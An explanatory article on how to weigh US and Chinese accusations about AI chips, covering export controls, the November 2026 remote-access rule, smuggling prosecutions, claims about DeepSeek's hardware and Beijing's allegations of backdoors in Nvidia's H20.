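# US and Chinese allegations about AI compute: how to judge them when each accuser gains either way

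## What are the two governments arguing about?

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the two governments have traded accusations about those chips since then. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of passing Nvidia chips to China in violation of American export controls, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of the company. On the Chinese side, the internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for Chinese buyers. The backdoors would supposedly let someone abroad track the chip or shut it off. Nvidia denied that any existed.

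The United States and China are each a *motivated accuser*, a state that gains when others believe its charge, whether or not the charge is true. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States led China in AI by at least a year and would "keep it that way" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Reports of Chinese firms evading US chip export controls help those in Washington who want the controls tightened. China restricts imports of Nvidia's H200 to push its technology companies towards domestic processors (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026), and a hidden off switch in American chips would give those companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei instead. Either side's charge may still be true, but because it might have been made anyway, the charge alone is weak evidence.

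A government may also withhold an accusation out of self-interest. ABC News reported that in November 2026 Trump suggested his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed export restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If Trump was right, Washington's silence about a company is weak evidence that the company has done nothing wrong.

Much of the judging is left to *third states*, meaning governments other than the American and Chinese ones that must decide what to believe or do about an allegation. Malaysia, where some of the disputed chips are located, is one example. Third states also face pressure. The US Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists import restrictions and blacklisting among the possible responses. A third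 state that sides with Washington may therefore have reasons other than the evidence.

### Why compute, and how the US measures it

*Compute* is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, and the chips that supply it. An *AI chip* is a processor built for this work, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, AMD's MI325X or Huawei's Ascend line. Developers wire thousands of them together in data centres.

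Compute is the easiest input to an AI model for a government to withhold. Algorithms are easy to copy and researchers can move abroad, but chips are physical goods that customs officers can stop. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet permitted them to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report relayed by Financial Express. A handful of US companies, led by Nvidia, design most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of those designs, so rules on a few companies cover most of the world's supply.

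There are also not enough AI chips to meet demand. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that new US rules might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the backlog of orders for newer chips would leave total revenue unaffected. Kress had shareholders to reassure, but her answer only makes sense if other buyers are waiting for chips.

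US regulators score chips by *total processing performance*, or TPP, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it operates on. In the regulation's own example, reprinted by the logistics firm GOMSA (2026), a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does a chip that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several lengths, its highest score counts. An H100 scores roughly 16,000.

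Data centres mix chips of different makes, so analysts often convert the total into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same processing power. Ten thousand chips with a TPP of 4,800 each add up to 48 million TPP, or about 3,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough. The H200, for example, has the same TPP as the H100 but is better at many tasks because its memory is faster, so some US rules limit memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

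There are two ways round the controls. *Diversion* means moving a controlled chip to a buyer or country that its licence or declaration does not cover. *Remote access* means renting compute in a data centre abroad without possessing the chips. The chips stay at their declared location, so the dispute is over who uses them. An inspector who found every declared chip in its rack in Malaysia would have good evidence against a charge of diversion but almost none about remote access.

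### The controls since 2022

The first US controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes US export rules, said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". A revision in October 2023 set the main threshold at 4,800 TPP (total processing performance) and added lower ones for chips with high performance for their size. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains that the lower thresholds stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a banned one. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below these thresholds, but in April 2025 Washington required a licence for it anyway, then in July promised to grant the licences. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200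 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP. One condition was that shipments to China stay under half of US shipments of the same product. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

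The H200 episode complicates both governments' complaints. By 11 May 2026 the Bureau had approved the export or transfer of 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Those figures come from a House committee report that the Associated Press described in *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports, several big Chinese internet firms got about 10,000 each, and on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.

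Washington accuses Chinese firms of getting chips illicitly while licensing a slightly older generation to some of China's largest firms, and Beijing protests at a technology blockade while holding American chips at its own border. Both positions are coherent. Licensing lets Washington screen customers and cap sales, which it can't do with smuggled chips, and China can object to being denied the best chips while protecting its own chipmakers from the second-best. Still, the conduct of both governments suggests that commercial and diplomatic bargaining shapes policy alongside the security concerns each cites publicly.

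### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The 2023 rules barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but seemed to let them rent time on those chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold the compute into China, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. On 16 November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang resigned over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the US Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public has commented on it.

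Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies more than 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 750 H100s. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls this threshold notably low. It is low, since Tencent's H200 approvals alone covered about two hundred times as many chips.

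Several provisions anticipate evasion:

- Separate sites that pool their work count as one data centre, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its capacity.
- A customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company counts as well.
- If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt.
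- Chips already installed come under the rule if their use changes.

Data centres that were already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. An exception for systems that only rank or recommend products and content requires a filing with the Bureau.

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because the Bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exemption for preapproved entities. According to The National Law Review (2026), recipients with a US parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if their suppliers report the chips' model, quantity, TPP, destination and end users each month. These reports could one day be good evidence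 of where chips went, but they go to a US agency, and the US is one of the accusers.

Sources disagree about when the rule took effect. The Associated Press wrote on 16 November that it took effect immediately. Two days later, WilmerHale read the text as taking effect only on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, which had not yet happened. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, dates publication to 19 November. Holland & Knight also gives that as the effective date, so it is the one to use. The 90 days therefore run to mid-February 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already declaring on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

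It is harder to say whether Chinese firms broke the law by renting chips *before* November 2026. The Bureau holds that they may have, because its 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. It now maintains that this phrase always included cases where such a company was the main remote user, taking more than half of a data centre's compute. But the Bureau had earlier advised that providing computational capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and, as WilmerHale points out, it had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. The law is similarly unclear on chips shipped to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) describes a potential loophole, created by the Commerce Department and open for about a year. The Bureau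 of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) maintains that the licence requirement had applied without a break since November 2023. An American charge about those years could therefore be factually accurate and still describe conduct that a careful lawyer at the time might have approved.

### Is there a rule that both sides accept?

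No treaty or agreement in force limits how much compute either state may own or rent, but the two governments have promised to talk. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, super intelligence or SI. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times article *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and the next exchange is due by November. The two sides also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The fact sheet's description includes no inspections or declarations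 of chips, and Trump did not seem to want any. "I'm not looking to open it up", he told reporters.

The presidents met again on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares this with the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention the military. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Beijing's summary of the meeting did not mention chip controls.

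Today's US charges concern American export law, which China does not accept as binding on it. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule, and the commerce ministry promised countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the September summit, by CBS News' account, both governments called on Iran to honour its own stated commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. No one can make the same appeal to China about compute, because it has made no such commitment. Beijing's charge doesn't rest on a shared rule either, since no agreement forbids a country to build tracking into the chips it exports. Some US senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips openly.

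A third state therefore has no text that both governments accept for judging either accusation. It can apply its own laws, as Singapore did when it investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about exported servers, but such an investigation addresses a narrower question than the one Washington is asking.

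## What has Washington alleged, and what has it shown?

Officials in Washington have told reporters that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses banned Nvidia chips, but they have published almost nothing to support this. Federal prosecutors have charged named people with smuggling chips, using purchase orders, bank records and emails as evidence, and some of the accused have admitted guilt. The prosecutors' evidence is much better, but it concerns the people who moved the chips, and prosecutors have not charged DeepSeek in any of these cases.

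### The charges against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, shook stock markets early in 2025 with models that rivalled some of the best American ones. It said it had trained on H800s, a slowed-down version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China and could sell there until October 2023. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek also had large volumes of H100s, which Washington has barred from China since 2022, and that it had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. Reuters did not name the official, and no document accompanied the claim. Nvidia replied that, according to its review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

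The little that has come out about those H100s since fits Nvidia's account slightly better. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, complained to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve its R1 model. According to Bloomberg's summary in *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), the help he described concerned H800s. Moolenaar was attacking Nvidia, so his reference to the legal chip is stronger evidence than Nvidia's own. But records about one model don't cover everything DeepSeek had in its data centres, so the June charge is unproven but not refuted.

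The next accusation came from the press. On 10 December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources who said DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwells, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100 and H200. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the alleged method. Someone installs the chips in a data centre in a country where Nvidia may sell them, though the sources did not specify which countries. After the site passes inspection by the companies that develop the server equipment, the owners dismantle the servers and ship the chips to China. Alleyne's *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Nvidia called the story "far-fetched" and unsubstantiated but promised to investigate any credible tip.

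Nvidia's denial is now less convincing, at least about the method. According to an indictment that prosecutors unsealed three months later, a contractor for the server maker Super Micro helped stage dummy servers that same December to deceive a US inspector, because the real ones had already gone to China. He has since pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Taiwan also indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports to China of B300s, a Blackwell chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested*. These cases don't show that DeepSeek obtained any chips, but the idea that someone would disguise a data centre to fool a visitor is no longer far-fetched.

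The most detailed accusation came on 23 February 2026. A senior Trump administration official, again unnamed, said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably clustered at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), DeepSeek did not respond and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" but did not address whether the chips existed. None of the three denied the charge, but DeepSeek rarely talks to reporters, so its silence is weak evidence that the charge is true.

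The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. That made the charge harder to test, because the absence of any trace of Blackwells in the model would have looked like a successful cover-up.

DeepSeek released a preview of the model, V4, on 24 April. Huawei said its own chips had done some of the training. DeepSeek acknowledged using Nvidia chips but did not say whether they were banned ones, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. "Some of the training" leaves a lot open, and later news suggests that Huawei's share was modest:

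- In June the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Huawei Ascend chips had handled the post-training of a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, as James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported. Post-training is the further adjustment of a model after the main training run, and a Huawei-led team did it.
- In November Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, described a plan to use Huawei's chips as the core training hardware for DeepSeek's *next* model. Li treats this as a possible step up from inference, meaning the running of finished models, to full training.

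If full training on Huawei chips would be new in 2027, V4's main training run probably used something else.

Outside researchers have since found support for half of the February charge. *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, matched numerical traces in V4's published weights to Blackwell chips. The official therefore seems to have been right about the type of chip, but the only evidence for the location is still the official's word. Whether anyone broke the law depends on that location, because shipping a Blackwell to Inner Mongolia would have been illegal, while renting one in Malaysia was arguably legal at the time.

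### The charges prosecutors took to court

On 1 October 2026 federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, owner of the California company Earthmade Computer, and accused him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China in 2023 and 2024. Lui allegedly told the manufacturers that the servers were for customers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where no US licence was needed, and then had freight companies send them on to China. An FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government.

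Unlike the officials who spoke about DeepSeek, the prosecutors described their evidence. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) follows one order through the indictment. The purchase order was for 27 servers with H100s, at about $7.6 million, and a packing list shows them leaving the Los Angeles area for Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China. Prosecutors also say that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies in 2024. The 27 servers account for only about a fortieth of the alleged $300 million, so the prosecution will need similar evidence for many more orders. But the email is unusually useful to a third state because, if it is genuine, someone in the Malaysian government received it,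 and Malaysia can look for its own copy.

In a case from March 2026, prosecutors allege that three men used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers, 600 of which contained a controlled chip, from a California supplier for about $170 million. The prosecutors relied on a signed document in which one of the men, Tommy Shad English, certified that the servers were not destined for China. According to Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026), the supplier became suspicious during a compliance review in January 2024, after English asked it to add his two partners to an email thread. The supplier replied that one partner's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in.

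The Super Micro case is by far the largest by value. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, the contractor accused of helping to stage the dummy servers. Prosecutors say the three conspired to divert about $2.5 billion of servers through a pass-through company. The servers contained chips such as the H200 and the B200, a Blackwell chip. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors did not charge the company itself.

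The table also lists two cases from late 2025. Courthouse News reports that prosecutors in Florida described a Tampa shell company that shipped chips through Thailand and Malaysia and received money from China. In Texas, prosecutors announced an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, in which one man was already awaiting sentence.

| Announced | Case | Accused | Alleged scale | Status when last reported |
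|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Florida shell company | 4 | 400 Nvidia chips exported, over $3.89 million received | Indicted |
| December 2025 | Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | 3 | Over $160 million in H100s and H200s | One awaiting sentence, two in custody |
| March 2026 | Super Micro | 3 | About $2.5 billion in servers | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| March 2026 | Thai front companies | 3 | Order of about $170 million | Charged |
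| October 2026 | Greg Lui, California | 1 | Over $300 million in servers | Charged |

In mid-November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors (Business Today, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). The five cases in the table involve 14 people, so they probably make up most of that tally. The Super Micro case accounts for about four-fifths of the value in the table, so if Liaw were acquitted and a court cut the figure for Sun, the total might fall from billions of dollars to hundreds of millions.

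The departments had their own reasons to publish the tally that week. Lutnick was under attack for failing to act against Megaspeed, and the same statement praised his work. It also claimed an 18-fold increase in penalties over the Biden years without giving the sums, as RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) pointed out. Without those sums, the increase is hard to check, whereas anyone can check the number of defendants against court records.

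### What an indictment adds

To get a federal indictment, prosecutors must persuade a grand jury that there is probable cause to think the accused committed a crime. A grand jury is a panel of citizens who hear only the prosecution's side. The standard is low, and grand juries seldom refuse to indict. Prosecutors charged English and his partners by criminal complaint, which needs only an agent's sworn statement and a judge's approval. The Department of Justice noted in its announcement of Operation Gatekeeper that a complaint is "a formal accusation of criminal conduct, not evidence".

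An indictment carries more weight than an anonymous briefing mainly because it can be tested in court. Prosecutors have named a person, a date and a shipment, and the defence gets to see the documents and call its own witnesses. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that Lui could face more than 20 years in prison, so he has every reason to expose a forged email or a misread packing list. If jurors aren't convinced beyond reasonable doubt, the government loses in public. The official who said there were Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia can't be publicly blamed if the claim is false, because the briefing was anonymous.

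A guilty plea is stronger evidence still, but American defendants often plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence, and some may admit to more than they did. Sun's plea is good evidence that servers went to China illegally and that someone faked an inventory to hide it. It is weaker evidence against Liaw, who pleaded not guilty, because a defendant can admit only to his own conduct. If Sun testifies, a jury may not believe him.

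Even if every defendant were convicted, much of Washington's broader charge would remain untested. Prosecutors have pursued sellers and brokers whom American police can arrest, because the buyers are in China and the US can't compel them to appear. The trials may therefore establish that H100s entered China without showing which company trained what on them. They also can't show how typical these schemes are, since prosecutors bring only the cases they discover and expect to win.

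### Who wanted the charges believed?

Washington was divided over chip sales to China throughout this period, and the DeepSeek charges mainly helped those who opposed them. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that selling advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei and other Chinese firms from catching up. Opponents feared that the chips would strengthen China's military. Reuters quoted two former Biden officials on the February charge. Chris McGuire said it showed "why exporting any AI chips to China is so dangerous", and Saif Khan concluded that H200 sales would be a "lifeline" for Chinese companies.

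The same thing happened with the Super Micro indictment. A day after prosecutors unsealed it, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, used it to ask Congress to limit Chinese firms' access to American AI chips wherever the chips are located, and to give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money (FDD 2026). In November the Bureau adopted a rule with much the same aim as the proposed limits. None of this makes the indictment less accurate, because the prosecutors' count of servers did not depend on the think tank's support.

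The dates look suspicious at first:

- The June 2025 official spoke between Washington's decision in April to require licences for the H20 and its promise in July to grant them.
- Operation Gatekeeper became public on 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that the controversy over Trump's decision overshadowed the smuggling case. The Information's story about DeepSeek followed two days later.
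- The February 2026 official spoke while Washington was considering whether to let DeepSeek itself buy H200s, and shortly before the expected release of a model that might have embarrassed the controls' defenders. Asked how the news would affect the H200 decision, the official declined to comment.

American chip policy changed so often that an accusation made on a random day between April 2025 and January 2026 would usually have fallen within a few weeks of a change. Besides reversing itself on the H20 and the H200, the administration floated a scaled-down Blackwell for China in August 2025 and later dropped the idea. The timing of the February accusation against DeepSeek is the hardest to attribute to chance, because the decision concerned DeepSeek itself. But an official who believed a true report about the company would also have chosen that moment to release it. Timing can help explain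 why an official made an accusation, but it is poor evidence of whether the accusation is true.

The official's anonymity is a bigger problem than the timing. The charge would be more credible from someone who favoured H200 sales, because it weakened the case for them, whereas a hawk would be expected to make it. Reuters presumably knows which side the official was on, but the public and other governments do not.

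There is also a less cynical explanation for Gatekeeper. Washington takes a 25 per cent cut of Nvidia's permitted sales to China, so it has an ordinary interest in stopping people who avoid both the licence and the tax, whatever it thinks of the danger. It has that interest even though prosecutors called chip exports a threat to national security on the day the president permitted them, a contrast that CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* pointed out.

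Nvidia, the main source of denials, was no more neutral than the accusers. It stood to lose its licensed Chinese sales if the hawks won, and its Southeast Asian sales if officials came to see the region as a smuggling route, which is roughly what happened in November 2026. It also earns money on chips that a customer in Malaysia later smuggles, at least until the smuggling is discovered. Its dismissal of the allegations as "far-fetched" was therefore about as weak as evidence as the unnamed sources it was answering. By October 2026 the company was speaking differently. After Lui's arrest it called smuggling "a losing proposition" and said that its own work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions.

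### The low estimate of Huawei's output

American officials have also made claims about how many chips China can produce. In June 2025, the same month as the H100 accusation, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers inside China. He did not show at the hearing how his bureau had reached the figure.

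A low number helped the case for keeping the controls. Sacks and Huang's argument depends on Huawei being able to fill the gap that Nvidia leaves, and a company that makes 200,000 chips a year can't fill much of it. By May 2026, Washington had approved the sale to Chinese companies of over four times as many H200-class chips as Kessler estimated Huawei could make in a full year, and each H200 is more powerful than a Huawei chip of the time. Anyone who accepted his estimate had good reason to expect approvals on this scale to transform China's supply. The low number also made Kessler's own agency look effective, since the controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep Huawei's output down.

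Kessler added that China was catching up quickly and that Americans should not have a false sense of security. He would have left that out if he only wanted to boast about the controls, but the warning also fits the case for tighter ones, so it isn't much of a concession.

The estimate and the smuggling charges can also be used to support each other. If Huawei makes few chips, DeepSeek must have got its computing power somewhere else, which makes smuggling more plausible. Khan reasoned in the other direction in February, when he said that Chinese companies' reliance on smuggled Blackwells underscored a "massive shortfall" of domestic chips. Each inference is reasonable on its own, but making both is circular, so a neutral government would need independent grounds for at least one of the claims.

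### Accusations that Washington held back

If US officials were sure in February 2026 that DeepSeek had smuggled Blackwell chips, one might have expected Washington to punish the company by putting it on the Entity List. This is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, which in practice cuts a company off from most American technology. Washington did not list DeepSeek, and an outsider could reasonably infer that the evidence was thin.

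A June 2026 report, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026), weakens that inference. According to the report, the administration came close to listing DeepSeek, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping. The absence of a penalty is therefore weak evidence of how strong the case was. The episode does not confirm that DeepSeek had Blackwells, because the ground for listing was help to China's military and intelligence services, not smuggling. The wish to shape relations with China led some officials to brief reporters and others to withhold a formal accusation.

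Washington sometimes makes accusations shortly before summits. On 23 April, weeks before Trump travelled to Beijing, the White House accused China of stealing American AI companies' intellectual property on an industrial scale. On 8 September, again just before a meeting with Xi, the US cyber defence agency accused Chinese companies of copying American models, according to AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026), though that charge is not about compute. Statements like these may be easier to make before a summit than listings because they commit the government to less. Trump can meet Xi a month after a rude statement, but a listing stops shipments, invites retaliation and requires another formal decision to undo. If so, Washington is most likely to hold back the accusations that would hurt its own interests, which are the ones an outsider would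 have most reason to believe.

Megaspeed may be a second example. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted the company blacklisted for months but that "Commerce has the pen". Commerce listed it later that month, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, once the scandal around Nvidia had made inaction embarrassing. Bessent had his own reasons to blame a colleague. Commerce may also have had motives for delay other than diplomacy. A New York Times report, relayed by Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, alleges that Lutnick tried to weaken the restrictions on AI chip sales to China. It also reports that a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to lead and his sons now run, will operate a Malaysian data centre expected to serve a Chinese technology company.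 Nobody has shown that this affected any decision about Megaspeed.

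## What has Beijing alleged, and what has it shown?

In 2025 China's internet regulator suggested that Nvidia had built hidden tracking and shut-off functions into its H20 AI chip, but neither the regulator nor Chinese state media seem to have published a test of the chip. The foreign ministry says American accusations against China are made up, usually without addressing the disputed facts. But some of Beijing's complaints are true, and American officials openly acknowledge it.

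### The summons over the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's normal security. Washington had lifted its ban on the chip only about two weeks earlier, and Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025).

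The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gave two grounds. It said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". The regulator didn't name the experts.

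Neither ground shows that the H20 had such functions. The lawmakers' bill, introduced in the House in May 2025, would require high-end chips to carry "security mechanisms" that detect smuggling, and it had not advanced since. Its sponsors presumably thought chips lacked these mechanisms, although they might not have known about a secret one. The technology could also be mature without being in the H20.

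The two grounds may also come partly from the same man. *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), an article from Yuyuantiantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, attributes the claim that the technology is mature to Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors. If Foster was among the regulator's experts, he had reason to make the technology sound ready, because he was arguing for his own bill.

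The summons was a mild step. Chinese law does not treat it as a penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Nvidia had more to fear from a formal cybersecurity review. The regulator opened a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and failed it 51 days later. Some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products, and many other companies became wary of them.

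### Nvidia's denial and the demand for proof

On the day of the summons, Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors that would "give anyone a remote way to access or control them". Read literally, that statement doesn't cover a chip that switches itself off without an outside signal. Five days later, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also denied that its processors had kill switches of any kind.

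NVIDIA also used the post to argue against Americans who want such switches. It compared their proposals to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip with serious flaws that gave the US government a way to read users' communications. The company would have denied a backdoor whether or not one existed, because admitting one would have destroyed its business in China and damaged it elsewhere. That risk also gave it a strong reason not to build one. But its denial covers only what its own staff know, and an intelligence agency that wanted a backdoor might try to hide it from the company's management.

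On 1 August a commentary titled "Nvidia, How Can We Trust You?" demanded "convincing security proof". According to the Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence*, the commentary warned of dangers including electric cars stopping on the motorway and equipment failing during remote surgery. The H20 is a data-centre chip, so these examples had little to do with it.

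China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, points out that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, never printed the commentary, although news outlets around the world reported that the paper had published it. The paper's commentary team posted it on the messaging app WeChat, with a video, under the name of a young editor who invited comments at the end. China Media Project reads the post as an attempt to make Nvidia uncomfortable without the weight of an official statement from the leadership. If so, a foreign government that took the post for a formal finding by the Party would have overestimated its authority.

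### The fullest technical case

The most detailed public argument came on 10 August from Yuyuantiantian. It described several ways in which someone could build a shut-off function into an H20:

- A circuit in the chip's power management module could cut the power, or push the voltage to an unstable level, once the chip had run for a set time or reached a set temperature.
- The firmware, meaning the built-in code that starts the chip, could check its location or authorisation and refuse to run.
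- An update to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use, could carry an instruction that activates a hidden function.

The designs are plausible, but Yuyuantiantian did not claim that anyone had found one in an H20. It quoted a specialist from Qianxin, a Chinese security company, who said that a manufacturer could add a shut-off circuit fairly easily during production, though at some cost. Qianxin is the sort of company that might have taken an H20 apart, but its specialist spoke only about what was feasible. Yuyuantiantian's own example was a chip that stops working after 500 hours, or about three weeks. Chinese companies had been running H20s for much longer than that, so they would have noticed such a failure.

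The best evidence Yuyuantiantian cited was a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which said that leading AI chips already have many of the functions needed to govern their use. These include ordinary security features. For example, a chip that runs only firmware its maker has signed protects its owner from hackers, but it also gives the maker some power over what the chip will run. So Nvidia may have the means to restrict its chips without having built anything it would call a kill switch.

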